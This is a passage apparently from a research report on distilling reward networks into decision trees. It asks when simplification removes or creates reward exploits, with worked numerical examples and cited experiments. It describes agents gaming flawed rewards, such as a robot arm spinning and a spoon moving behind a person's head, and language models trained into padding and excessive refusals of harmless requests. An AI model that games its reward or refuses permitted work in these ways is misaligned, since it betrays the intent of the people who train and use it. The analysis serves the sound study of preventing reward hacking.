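An agent trained on S still moves to the faulty state and stays there. With γ = 0.99, it earns 100 under S and 0 under R, ignoring the steps it takes to get there. Staying in the other state would have earned 90 under R, so the agent loses 90. In the expression above, A is 0, B is 1 and C is 10, which gives 100 − 10 = 90. The pointwise bound allows a loss of 200, which is more than the agent could lose.

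Distance from the faulty state offers some protection. If the agent earns no reward on the way there, the trip is worthwhile under S only when it takes ten steps or fewer, because 100 × 0.99¹¹ is below 90. If the states along the way also give a reward of 0.9, the agent loses no reward by travelling and will make the trip however long it takes.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) tests a reward with the same kind of fault in a maze where an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. This reward, called Mirage, matches the gold reward except near one spot, far from the agent and on the other side of the wall, where it gives more reward than at the goal. The researchers used EPIC to measure Mirage's distance from the gold reward on data from random behaviour, an expert and a mixture of the two. EPIC is an earlier metric that ignores scale and potential shaping and runs from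 0 to 1. They also trained agents on each reward and scored them on the gold reward, where scores nearer zero are better.

| Training reward | Distance on random data (× 1,000) | Distance on expert data (× 1,000) | Distance on mixed data (× 1,000) | Gold return of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Network trained on comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
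| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's data, Mirage was indistinguishable from the gold reward within the accuracy of the estimate. The network scored as much further from the gold reward on the same data but trained a far better agent. Random behaviour, like the expert's, rarely reached the false goal, so random data also put the two rewards in the wrong order. Only the mixture exposed the fault, because it often got round the wall and then strayed from the expert's route. Mirage was written by hand rather than distilled, and it is not a tree, but the comparison shows how a fidelity score can be better for the more dangerous of two rewards.

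In a less contrived case from the same experiments, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trained a reward network and a policy together from an expert's demonstrations. The policies trained alongside two such networks scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as agents trained on the gold reward. New agents trained from scratch on the finished networks scored −27.3 and −30.7. The researchers suggest that the networks gave reasonable rewards for the steps the first policies took but not for those the new agents took. A distilled surrogate faces the same risk if its data come from an agent trained on R, since the agent later trained on S will also start from scratch.

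A formal guarantee has to link the states in the data to the states the new policies visit. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* does this by multiplying the average error by a factor for how much more often the new policies visit a state than it appears in the data, but no finite factor exists for a state that was never sampled. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves one error bound for a reward model whose data distribution stays fixed and a separate one, using reweighted data, for a distribution that shifts. The usual check on held-out states applies to the fixed case, since it limits S's error on states like those in X, and training then moves the agent away from those states.

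The harder the policy optimises the surrogate S, the further it moves from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty that developers commonly use to keep a language model near a reference policy. Under that penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(S/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely answers. S correctly gives 0.9 to all but one, and gives the last 1.0 although it is worth 0. With τ = 0.1, the policy picks the bad answer about three times in 10,000. With τ = 0.01, it picks it 69 per cent of the time. S and its average error on the reference policy's answers, 0.0001, are the same in both cases.

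*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies policies with exponential weights of this kind, so it evaluates a learned reward by the true reward its policy obtains instead of by prediction error on the reference data. A distiller can apply the same standard by training an agent on S and averaging S − R over the states it visits. This requires a training run, but it measures the error on the states that determine the agent's return.

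### When merging reward values is safe

A tree gives the same reward to different states, but if the resulting reward function is a *simplification* of the original reward R, an agent that improves on it can never do worse on R. Skalse and colleagues define a simplification of R as a reward function that may turn a strict preference between two policies into a tie, but never reverses a preference or breaks an existing tie.

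The proof that nearly every pair of reward functions is hackable also rules out useful simplifications when all policies are considered. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions and rewards that depend only on the current step. A tree on a finite grid meets these conditions, so the result applies to S and R as well as to R and G. The proof requires only that the set of policies include some policy and every slight change to its action probabilities. It therefore still applies when the set is limited to policies that are close to optimal, or to those that are nearly deterministic.

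A tree that never ranks a worse state above a better one can still favour the wrong policy when policies divide their time between states. Suppose R gives 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 to states A, B and C. A tree puts A and B in one leaf with value 0.8 and gives C its correct 0.3. Under R, spending half the time in A and half in C averages 0.65, which is better than the 0.6 from staying in B. Under the tree, the same mixture averages 0.55, which is worse than the 0.8 from staying in B.

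More simplifications are possible when the set of policies is finite, as with the deterministic policies of a finite environment, but some policies still cannot be tied without tying others. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. For one ranking of the four, they found a reward function that ties the two worst policies, but none that ties the middle two and still separates the rest. Tying any three always tied the fourth as well. A general test for whether a simplification exists depends on how varied the policies are and how many ties R already contains. Knowing that one exists does not produce a tree, however, and tree-fitting algorithms minimise squared error without taking the ranking of policies into account.

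The cleaning robot is a simpler example of safe merging. A reward of 1 for each room is safe as long as cleaning more rooms is never worth less than cleaning fewer. But the robot can clean each room only once, while a control agent can collect reward from the same leaf at every step. If A and B share a leaf and everything else gives no reward, the tree assigns a higher return to eleven steps in B than to ten in A. Under R, ignoring discounting, the eleven steps in B are worth 6.6 and the ten in A are worth 10.

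Leaving out a feature can also be safe. If all three rooms are worth 1, a reward that omits only the kitchen never reverses a preference, but a reward for the attic alone does, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a reward that omits relevant features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The proof assumes that each further increase in one feature adds less benefit and requires giving up more of the others. A small tree often omits relevant features, but whether the proof's assumptions about benefits and trade-offs hold depends on the task.

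*Correlated Proxies* calls the ban on any reversal too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be. They suggest ignoring reversals between policies whose true returns are nearly equal. The pointwise bound gives a guarantee of this weaker kind. If the tree S is within e of R everywhere, it never reverses two policies whose returns under R differ by more than 2e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a reversal can therefore lose the agent at most 20 points of true return. The guarantee covers every pair of policies, including mixed ones, but it requires the tree's error to stay within e in every state, which small trees rarely achieve.

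### Adding the network's own error

Everything so far measures the loss under R, as if R were right. To measure regret, apply the visited-state identity to G and split the error in two:

J(π, S) − J(π, G) = (average of (S − R) + average of (R − G)) / (1 − γ),

with both averages over the states π visits. If S is within e of R everywhere and R is within f of G, the earlier argument limits the regret from training on S to 2(e + f)/(1 − γ). For training on R, the limit is 2f/(1 − γ). With e and f both at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, these come to 40 and 20.

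Worst-case bounds of this kind add the sizes of the two errors and ignore their signs, so they always favour R and cannot show that distillation helps, even when it does. A distiller can look for large values of S − R by running the network on any state, but assessing R − G is harder because it requires human judgement. A directly learned tree has no R, so assessing any of its error requires human judgement.

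If the surrogate S matches the original reward network R perfectly, the average of S − R is zero for every policy, so every exploit of R also works on S. S can improve on R only where S − R has the opposite sign to R − G, which is R's error relative to the intended reward G, in states that an agent trained on S or R would visit.

A surrogate S that partly corrects the original reward network R may not reduce the policy's loss. Suppose a state has a true reward G of 0.2 but R scores it 0.9, and all three functions give the alternative state 0.6. An agent trained on R stays in the first state and loses 0.4 per step, or 40 over 100 steps. If S scores that state 0.7, it removes more than a quarter of R's error, but an agent trained on S still stays there and loses 40. If S scores it 0.5, the score is still 0.3 too high, but the agent chooses the alternative and loses nothing.

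Two harmless approximations can also combine into a harmful one. Suppose G ranks three policies a < b < c, and R ranks a below the other two but ties b and c, so R never reverses G. A surrogate S with small fitting errors might rank them a < c < b. This doesn't reverse R, which ties b and c, but it does reverse G. Skalse and colleagues note that the absence of reversals in each step does not, in general, carry over to the combination. A reversal cannot happen if R is a simplification of G and S is a simplification of R, since neither step would break a tie.

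*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which R − G is disastrous even though R fits the comparisons as well as any reward could. An agent starts in a waiting state that gives no reward. Each attempt to leave has a small probability of moving it to a doorway, which gives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move to a payoff state, which gives a large reward and returns it to the waiting state. The people comparing steps take into account where each state leads, so the reward that best explains their choices equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant, and is high for the doorway. The best policy for that reward stays in the doorway forever and averages a true reward of −1 per step.

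Suppose attempts to leave succeed one time in ten and the payoff is 100. The best policy averages 8.25 per step under G. If we set the learned reward's constant so that the waiting state gets 0, the doorway gets 82.5 and the payoff state gets 91.75. A tree with three leaves reproduces these values exactly, and an agent trained on it stays in the doorway.

A tree with two leaves must merge two neighbouring states. If the three states are equally common in the data, variance splitting merges the doorway with the payoff state and gives both about 87, with a total squared error of 43. The agent still stays in the doorway. Merging the waiting state with the doorway instead gives both about 41 and leaves the payoff state at 91.75. The doorway is then no better than the waiting state, so the agent moves on to the payoff whenever it can and earns the full 8.25 per step. Variance splitting would not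 produce this tree, because its squared error is about eighty times as large.

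## When simplification removes an exploit and when it keeps it

A surrogate can lose an exploit of R in three ways. The faulty states may share a leaf with many sound ones, so that the leaf's average reward barely reflects the error. The surrogate may leave out the feature that the exploit depends on. Or the exploit may depend on an enormous reward from R that no leaf can match. All three can also remove accurate parts of R, because none of them depends on whether R is wrong.

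### Averaging inside a leaf

Suppose a leaf holds 1,000 sampled states that all deserve a reward of 1. R gives 1 to 995 of them and wrongly gives 10 to the other five. The value of the leaf is

(995 × 1 + 5 × 10) / 1,000 = 1.045.

Replacing R with S removes almost all of the exploit. Under R, an agent earns 900 more for 100 steps in a faulty state than for 100 steps in a sound one. Under S, it earns the same for both, and only 4.5 more than it should for 100 steps anywhere in the leaf.

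The tree could still give the five states their own leaf. Splitting a leaf of n states into groups of n₁ and n₂, whose average outputs differ by d, lowers the squared error by n₁n₂d²/n. Here the reduction is 5 × 995 × 81 / 1,000, or about 403. If the pruning penalty α is 600, the algorithm rejects the split, even when a single threshold would separate the faulty states.

This protection lasts only while faulty states are rare in the sample. If 600 of the 1,000 states are faulty when the distiller refits S to R, the value of the leaf rises to 6.4. Splitting the leaf would then lower the squared error by 19,440, so the algorithm splits it if any threshold allows it, and the faulty states give the full 10 again. Even without a split, this leaf becomes a better choice than a neighbouring leaf worth 2 once faulty states make up more than a ninth of the sample.

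S gives 1.045 for every state in the leaf, so it does not itself draw the agent to the faulty ones. They could still fill the sample because they are the easiest to reach, or because the distiller collected states from an agent that had learned to seek them out by training on R. An agent that already exploits R is therefore a poor source of data for a surrogate meant to remove the exploit.

### Frequent errors survive pruning

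How much squared error a split removes depends on the size of the difference and the number of states it affects. Fixing a small, widespread error can therefore remove more squared error than fixing a large, rare one. Suppose R scores 1,000 driving states and its output contains three independent patterns.

| Pattern in R | States affected | Change in reward | Squared error removed if split first |
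|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole (wrong) | 5 | +9 | 403 |
| Penalty for collisions (right) | 20 | −5 | 490 |
| Bonus for driving straight (spurious) | 500 | +2 | 1,000 |

With α = 600, the tree keeps only one split, the spurious bonus. Each half of the tree then holds about 10 of the collision states and needs its own split to penalise them. Each of those splits reduces the error by only 245, half of the 490 in the table, so the collision penalty returns only when α falls below 245. The bonus is the first split, so no value of α keeps the collision penalty and drops the bonus, and changing the tree size cannot solve the problem.

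Wang and colleagues describe the same kind of selection in language models. They use the term "survivor features" for traits, such as wordiness and deferential formatting, that remain when a complex judgement is reduced to a single score. A model can produce these traits more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so training amplifies them. The table shows how distillation could select for such features a second time.

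### Two trees that confused correlates with causes

Trees learned directly from human ratings have failed in this way. Bewley and Lecue recorded agents training on each task's own reward, then had 62 people each rate ten pairs of recordings per task. Agents trained on the resulting trees did well on two tasks and badly on the other two, RoboCar and FoodLava.

In RoboCar, a car must drive round obstacles to a goal that moves between runs. The first two splits in the tree sensibly gave the highest reward close to the goal and a smaller one at a moderate distance. The later splits penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of its starting position. The car always starts facing the same way, so goals in that direction are easier to reach, and most of the successful recordings showed it driving forward.

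Another pair of splits rewarded the car for facing away from a distant goal. In many successful runs, the car had first turned away to get round an obstacle, while in many failed runs it had driven straight at the goal and got stuck. Bewley and Lecue note that a penalty for touching an obstacle would have captured the real cause. They suspect that people had not marked down collisions consistently enough for the tree to include one.

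In the training run examined, the agent learned within 50 episodes to avoid the penalised regions, but then mostly settled for moderate rewards and never fully prioritised the goal. Episodes 950 and 975 both ranked in the top tenth by the tree's reward. The car behaved as people wanted in episode 950, but in episode 975 it drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it.

FoodLava is a maze with food in one corner. The tree gave a large reward across the upper third of the maze, so the agent solved most of the maze and then had no reason to continue to the food. Bewley and Lecue suggest that most recorded runs that reached the upper third also reached the food. Their method spreads credit evenly over a run, so it could not separate the effect of reaching the upper third on the ratings from the effect of reaching the food.

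Biased recordings do not fully explain these failures. When a program with access to the gold reward labelled the same recordings, the RoboCar agents did as well as the agent in the recordings, and the FoodLava agents did only slightly worse. But Bewley and Lecue also updated the tree after every 60 labels from the program and used it to choose the next pairs, which they could not do with the human survey. The comparison therefore does not show whether the labels or the choice of pairs made the difference.

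A distilled tree would inherit the same confusion if R had already learned it.

### Causal confusion in reward networks

Reward networks do learn such confusions, even from large amounts of data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 52,326 comparisons, which a program labelled using a hidden true reward, and then trained agents on the finished networks. The three tasks were touching a target with a robot arm (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Test accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons that the network predicted correctly.

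| Task | Test accuracy of network | True return, trained on network | True return, trained on true reward | Success rate, network | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

On every task, the reward network gave a higher reward to the agent trained on its output than to the agent trained on the true reward. So reinforcement learning had worked, and the problem was in the network's reward.

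The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. Fast joint movement correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, so the network learned to add a small reward for speed, and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in the data. The feeding agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The spoon had approached from the front in nearly all the recorded data, so the network had learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth instead of a lower absolute distance.

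The pruning arithmetic suggests that distillation would treat these two errors differently, although nobody appears to have tried it on these networks. The speed bonus was small over the range of the data, so a small tree might well leave it out. The spoon's position probably accounts for much of the feeding network's output, so a tree that closely matches the network would have to split on it and would copy the error.

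The evidence on whether larger networks are more prone to such confusion is mixed. Tien and colleagues compared a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to one with three layers of 256, measuring each network's EPIC distance from the true reward (lower is better). The larger network was slightly closer on states like those in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the states that agents reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

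The hopeful hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the agents' performance only partly followed it. With 780 comparisons, agents trained with larger networks tended to perform worse. With 52,326 comparisons, the feeding agents improved steadily as the network grew, while the Reacher agents improved at first and then did worse than those trained with the smallest network. Even the smallest of these networks is far larger than a tree with a dozen leaves, and all of them were trained on comparisons, not to imitate another network.

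### Using fewer features

Removing irrelevant inputs helped more reliably than shrinking the network. The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. As Tien and colleagues removed other inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, the agent's performance rose almost in proportion to the number removed. The Feeding task did not benefit, because its main error involved the spoon's position, which the reward depends on.

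Removing an input that matters can make the trained agent fail almost every time. In another feeding experiment, the reward network had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the network had all the relevant inputs. The agent itself did not need to observe the food to do the task, since one trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without doing so.

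In itch scratching, removing inputs, adding data and enlarging the network had all failed, but performance improved sharply when the network received a feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. A small tree would probably need such a feature even more, because a scratch depends on contact, force and movement together and would take several splits to describe.

Work on language models also shows that limiting a reward to a few features gives little protection against exploits if they are the wrong features. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built reward formulas by hand to imitate a large reward model, which also served as the gold reward. They trained language models on each formula with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the formula rewarded only length, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500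 steps and then fell, while the length score kept rising.

Multiplying length by a penalty for repetition reduced the decline. Multiplying by relevance to the question as well largely prevented it, but relevance alone failed much as length alone did. The best version used one formula for open-ended questions and another for questions with a definite answer, which makes it a tree with a single split and a formula in each leaf. The gold reward rose throughout training on both datasets with this version.

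This is one of the few experiments that train a policy on a simple function imitating a neural reward, R. But the results were also scored with R, so any error in R counted as correct. The experiment shows that a function of a few well-chosen features can keep matching R during training, but not whether simplification corrects R's errors.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) compared a simple reward with a standard one more directly in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They had a language model score each answer on 13 named features, such as factuality and readability, and added the answer's length as a 14th. They then learned a coefficient for each feature from comparisons. Like the reward trees, this reward was learned directly rather than distilled.

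To test for overoptimisation, they used a separate reward model as the gold reward and had it label the comparisons. They generated up to 256 answers to each question, kept the one the learned reward scored highest, and checked whether the gold score kept rising as the number of answers grew. A rank correlation of 1 means the two scores always rose together.

| Learned reward | Rank correlation, assistant dialogues | Rank correlation, Reddit replies |
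|---|---|---|
| 14 coefficients, features scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| 14 coefficients, features scored by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard reward network built on Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The GPT-3.5 version was tested on at most 16 answers per question, which is an easier test, so the two Flan-T5 rows are the fairer comparison. In those rows, the simple reward was clearly more robust. It was also more stable when Go and colleagues trained two copies of each reward on separate halves of the data. The copies with 14 coefficients gave similar scores to the chosen answers, while the standard networks' scores diverged.

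But having few coefficients may not be the main reason for the advantage. When another language model judged answers from the dialogues, those chosen by the standard network beat a random answer 59 per cent of the time. Those chosen by a single helpfulness score won 71 per cent of the time. Using six features raised this to 75 per cent and using all fourteen gave 74, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the gain over the standard network therefore came from asking a language model to rate helpfulness. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset was too small for the standard network, whereas the prompted model could use what it had learned from a huge amount of text. A tree distilled from R lacks that outside knowledge unless an engineer supplies it through the features. Choosing the best of several answers also tests a reward less severely than long reinforcement learning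 can.

### Limiting the largest reward

A tree's leaf values are averages of R's outputs, so they cannot exceed the highest output in the data. A soft tree averages its leaves, so it has the same limit. A formula has no such limit unless its form or inputs impose one. In Reacher, the network's reward kept growing as the arm spun faster, whereas a tree that split on speed would have given no extra reward for speeds beyond its last threshold.

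Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain when such limits matter. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as the true value plus an error and ask how often the error is extremely large. The probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially if the error distribution is *heavy-tailed*, and at least exponentially fast if it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

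The usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy is based on the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies behave identically. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the reward error has a heavy tail. Suppose the reference policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t², and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t but otherwise behaves the same. The average reward rises by about 10 or more, however large t is, while the KL divergence is about 0.08 when t is 1,000 and about 0.00015 when t is a million. The new policy can therefore earn a much higher reward without being more useful, even though it remains almost identical to the reference policy.

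If no reward can exceed 100, the same trick requires the policy to reach the maximum a tenth of the time, which takes a KL divergence of about 0.6. Kwa and colleagues say a bounded or light-tailed reward can prevent the catastrophic case. The limit must apply to each reward separately, as it does in a tree. Capping only the policy's average reward doesn't solve the problem, because a few enormous rewards can still bring the average up to the cap.

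This protection may address a danger that many reward networks do not have. Kwa and colleagues scored thousands of token sequences with two open reward models, and the score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, and the sequence was so improbable that doing so would have meant a KL divergence of more than 13. However, these results come from language models, and a control task whose speeds or distances can grow without limit may behave differently.

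Bounding the reward also does not guarantee a good policy. In the earlier example of two rooms, a bounded surrogate with an error of only 0.1 per step could reduce the agent's return by 20. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation leads to ever higher true value when the error has a light tail, but they assume that the error is independent of the true value and that the true value has no upper limit. A tree breaks the first assumption because S is constant inside each leaf, which makes the error S − G rise by exactly as much as G falls.

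According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when the true value has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and eventually harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds a case where this effect reverses, so that a lighter tail in the error makes the true value fall to zero sooner. Knowing that a surrogate is bounded is therefore not enough to predict whether training on it will help.

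### Deleting the suspect features

An engineer who can read a reward can try to delete an error deliberately, rather than rely on simplification to remove it by chance. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models. Its method starts with two models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, and does not use the original reward model.

First, they train a new reward network to explain how the behaviour changed. For each prompt, the network receives one answer from the later model and four from the earlier one, and learns to give the later model's answer the highest reward. They tested these reconstructions against five known reward models. The reconstructed and known rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs.

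Training the earlier model again on the reconstructed reward produced nearly the same policy as the original reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to those of the original trained model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it favoured neither.

Next, Beigi and colleagues split the reward into a sum using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a small number of active features. Each feature adds its activity times a fixed coefficient. They then took examples where the model was known to have exploited its reward and looked for features that raised the reward by at least two standard deviations more than usual. They found 22 such features for overlong answers, including padding and needless caveats, and 19 for excessive refusals. The suspect features' total contribution separated hacked from normal answers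 well, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The last step is to retrain the model in one of four ways. Method A drops the suspect features from the reward. Method B subtracts their contribution as a penalty. Method C maximises the remaining reward while keeping the suspect contribution below a limit. Method D avoids reinforcement learning. It samples 16 answers to each prompt, picks the best under method B's reward, and discards that answer if the suspect features still contribute too much. It then trains the model to imitate the selected answers that remain.

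The first two result columns below come from a test with a known gold reward. The next two cover overlong answers, and the last two cover refusals.

| Method | Gold reward | Training reward minus gold | Share of answers longer and worse | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
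| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 0.35 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Smaller policy updates | 3.68 | 1.55 | 0.38 | 52.5% | 20.1% | 89.5% |
| Clipped rewards | 3.72 | 1.48 | 0.36 | 53.8% | 19.5% | 89.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM, a reward model trained to ignore irrelevant information | 3.95 | 1.08 | – | – | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| A: drop features | 4.21 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
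| B: penalise features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| C: limit features | 4.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| D: imitate clean answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

All four methods beat every alternative on the gold reward. Clipping rewards, the closest equivalent to the limit a tree imposes, raised the gold reward by 0.20, while dropping the suspect features raised it by 0.69.

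The gain probably came from deleting features, not from simplifying the reward. Training on the whole reconstructed reward gave almost the same policy as before, and the autoencoder's training penalised it for changing the reward. Writing the reward as a sum of sparse features should therefore have left the exploits in place until someone removed them. Method B's lead over method A also fits this explanation, since B acts more strongly on the same features. But Beigi and colleagues did not train a model on the full set of sparse features with nothing deleted, which would have settled the matter. They also did not delete an equal number of features at random to check that the choice of features mattered.

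Beigi and colleagues also needed about 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking, which they acknowledge limits the method's use against exploits nobody has anticipated. All of the evidence comes from language models, so it does not show that the same repair would work in a control task.

Deletion would also work differently in a tree. The sparse features add up to a total, so an engineer can remove one without changing the others. Removing a split merges two leaves, and the merged leaf needs a new value. In the driving example, averaging the two values would turn a bonus of 2 for half the states into a bonus of 1 for all of them, which does not change how policies rank when all runs have the same length.

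## Exploits at thresholds and inside leaves

Merging states can also create exploits that R did not have. In a *threshold exploit*, an agent takes advantage of where a leaf's edge lies or of differences between states that share a leaf.

### Different states, same reward

Suppose a car's gold cost per step is the square of its speed, which ranges from 0 to 4. A tree splits once, at speed 2, and predicts the average cost within each leaf. If the data cover all speeds evenly, the tree predicts 4/3, or about 1.33, for the lower leaf and about 9.33 for the upper leaf.

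The car now also earns a reward of twice its speed at every step for the distance it covers, which gives it an incentive to drive faster. This part of the reward is the same in G and S.

| Speed | Earned for distance | Gold cost | Gold total | Cost in the tree | Total in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.99 | 3.98 | 3.96 | 0.02 | 1.33 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | −8 | 9.33 | −1.33 |

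The gold reward is highest at a speed of 1. The tree gives every speed below 2 the same penalty, so the agent drives at 1.99 and gets almost none of the gold reward it could have earned.

Changing the leaf's value would not slow the car. If the lower leaf's penalty were 4 instead of 1.33, the agent would still drive at 1.99, because going slower would not reduce the penalty and going faster would still be worse. More splits do help. With ten leaves of equal width, the agent drives at just under 1.2 and loses only 0.04 per step. A soft boundary with a sharpness of 10 also slows the car, to about 1.64.

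The loss depends on the agent having an incentive to move towards the bad side of the leaf. Discounting alone can provide one, since a reward at the end of a trip is worth more the sooner it comes. Without any such incentive, the agent has no reason to prefer or avoid the worst state in a leaf.

The aircraft-chasing tree that Bewley and colleagues learned directly from comparisons had leaves of this kind. It had no test for distances below 43.3, so a step 43 units from the other aircraft got the same reward as an otherwise identical step at the ideal distance of 20, although its gold reward was 23 lower. Another leaf mixed ordinary states with a few that had very low gold rewards, and Bewley and colleagues suggest that a further split, perhaps at the altitude limit, would have separated them. Agents that planned with this tree still scored slightly better than agents that planned with the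 gold reward, presumably because the tree gave them no incentive to stay farther away.

### Edges in the wrong place

A tree can split on the right variable but at the wrong threshold. In Bewley and Lecue's FoodLava maze, each coordinate runs from 0 to 10, and the food fills the corner where both are at least 8. The gold reward is 1 for each step in the food, −1 for each step in a strip of lava along one side, and 0 elsewhere.

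If the data contain no states with a vertical position between 7.0 and 8.2, the tree puts the edge midway, at 7.6. An agent that stops there collects the full reward of the top leaf for the rest of the run but earns nothing under the gold reward. If the edge were at 8.4, the agent would walk slightly further than necessary and lose almost nothing. A leaf should therefore be too small rather than too large around something valuable, and the reverse around a hazard, but squared error does not account for this difference.

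Bewley and Lecue found both loose and tight edges in trees learned directly from a program's comparisons. When the program compared recordings of an earlier agent, the high-reward leaf extended too far below the food, and some of the new agents stopped just short of it. When the program instead compared the learning agent's own runs, one tree had edges at 7.95 and 8.06, almost exactly on the boundary of the food. The agent trained with that tree learned to reach the food quickly and consistently, and its occasional failures came from getting stuck elsewhere in the maze.

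Edges are least reliable around leaves that contain very few states. Leaf 13 of the aircraft-chasing tree got its high reward from a single misleading time step, but it covers a whole region of states. An agent that could keep its aircraft in that region would collect the high reward at every step. The agents' good scores suggest that none of them settled there.

The harm such a leaf can do depends on how the algorithm sets its value. Bewley and Lecue first tried fitting all the leaf rewards together by least squares. This gave extreme values to leaves that only very good or very bad runs had visited, even if the visit lasted a single step.

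In an invented example, a 20-step flight has a return of 40. It spends 19 steps in leaves worth 1 each and one step in a leaf that no other flight visits. Least squares can match this return by giving that leaf a value of 21. Their final method spreads the return evenly over the flight's steps, which gives the leaf a value of 2. An agent that stayed in the leaf for 20 steps would get a total reward of 420 under least squares and 40 under the final method.

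Distillation does not average over a flight in this way, so a leaf with one state takes R's output for that state. If R gives 10 to one state in a leaf and 1 to the other 999, splitting off the odd state reduces the squared error by about 81. If the pruning penalty is lower than that, the tree keeps the split, and S gives 10 to every state in the new leaf. If the 10 was a mistake, S also applies it to neighbouring states that R may have scored correctly.

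### Rewards that no longer cancel

Some rewards are harmless only because they cancel over time. Engineers often give an agent a small reward for getting closer to its goal, so that it doesn't have to find the goal by luck. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to do this safely. Its method, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ(s) is the *potential* of s. Without discounting, this is the change in potential. If an agent moves through states with potentials of 0, 3 and 6 and back to the first, the added rewards are +3, +3 and −6. They total zero around any loop, so the agent can't accumulate them by going in circles.

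With discounting, a run that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T after T steps collects a total shaping reward of γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever its route. Shaping is therefore guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if Φ is zero wherever a run can end. The guarantee also assumes that Φ stays fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

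Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures to rewards without this form. In a talk on their paper, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 description of one. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes another, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

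A tree can introduce this fault even when the original reward, R, doesn't have it. Suppose a loop has ten steps with a reward of −0.1 and one with +1, so its total reward under R is zero. If the tree rounds the small penalties to 0 but keeps the +1, each loop earns 1. In a run of 200 steps, the agent can complete 18 loops and earn 18.

Ordinary tree fitting can produce almost exactly this result. For example, a sample of 1,000 steps might contain 10 with a reward of +1, 100 with −0.1 and 890 with 0, where a single threshold can separate each group. Splitting off the +1 steps lowers the squared error by about 10, and then splitting off the −0.1 steps lowers it by only 0.9. If the pruning penalty is between those two values, the tree keeps only the first split and assigns a reward of about −0.01 to all the other steps. Each loop then earns about 0.9.

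The opposite error is also possible. If a tree keeps one large penalty but rounds away the ten small gains that offset it, the agent may avoid a detour it needs to take.

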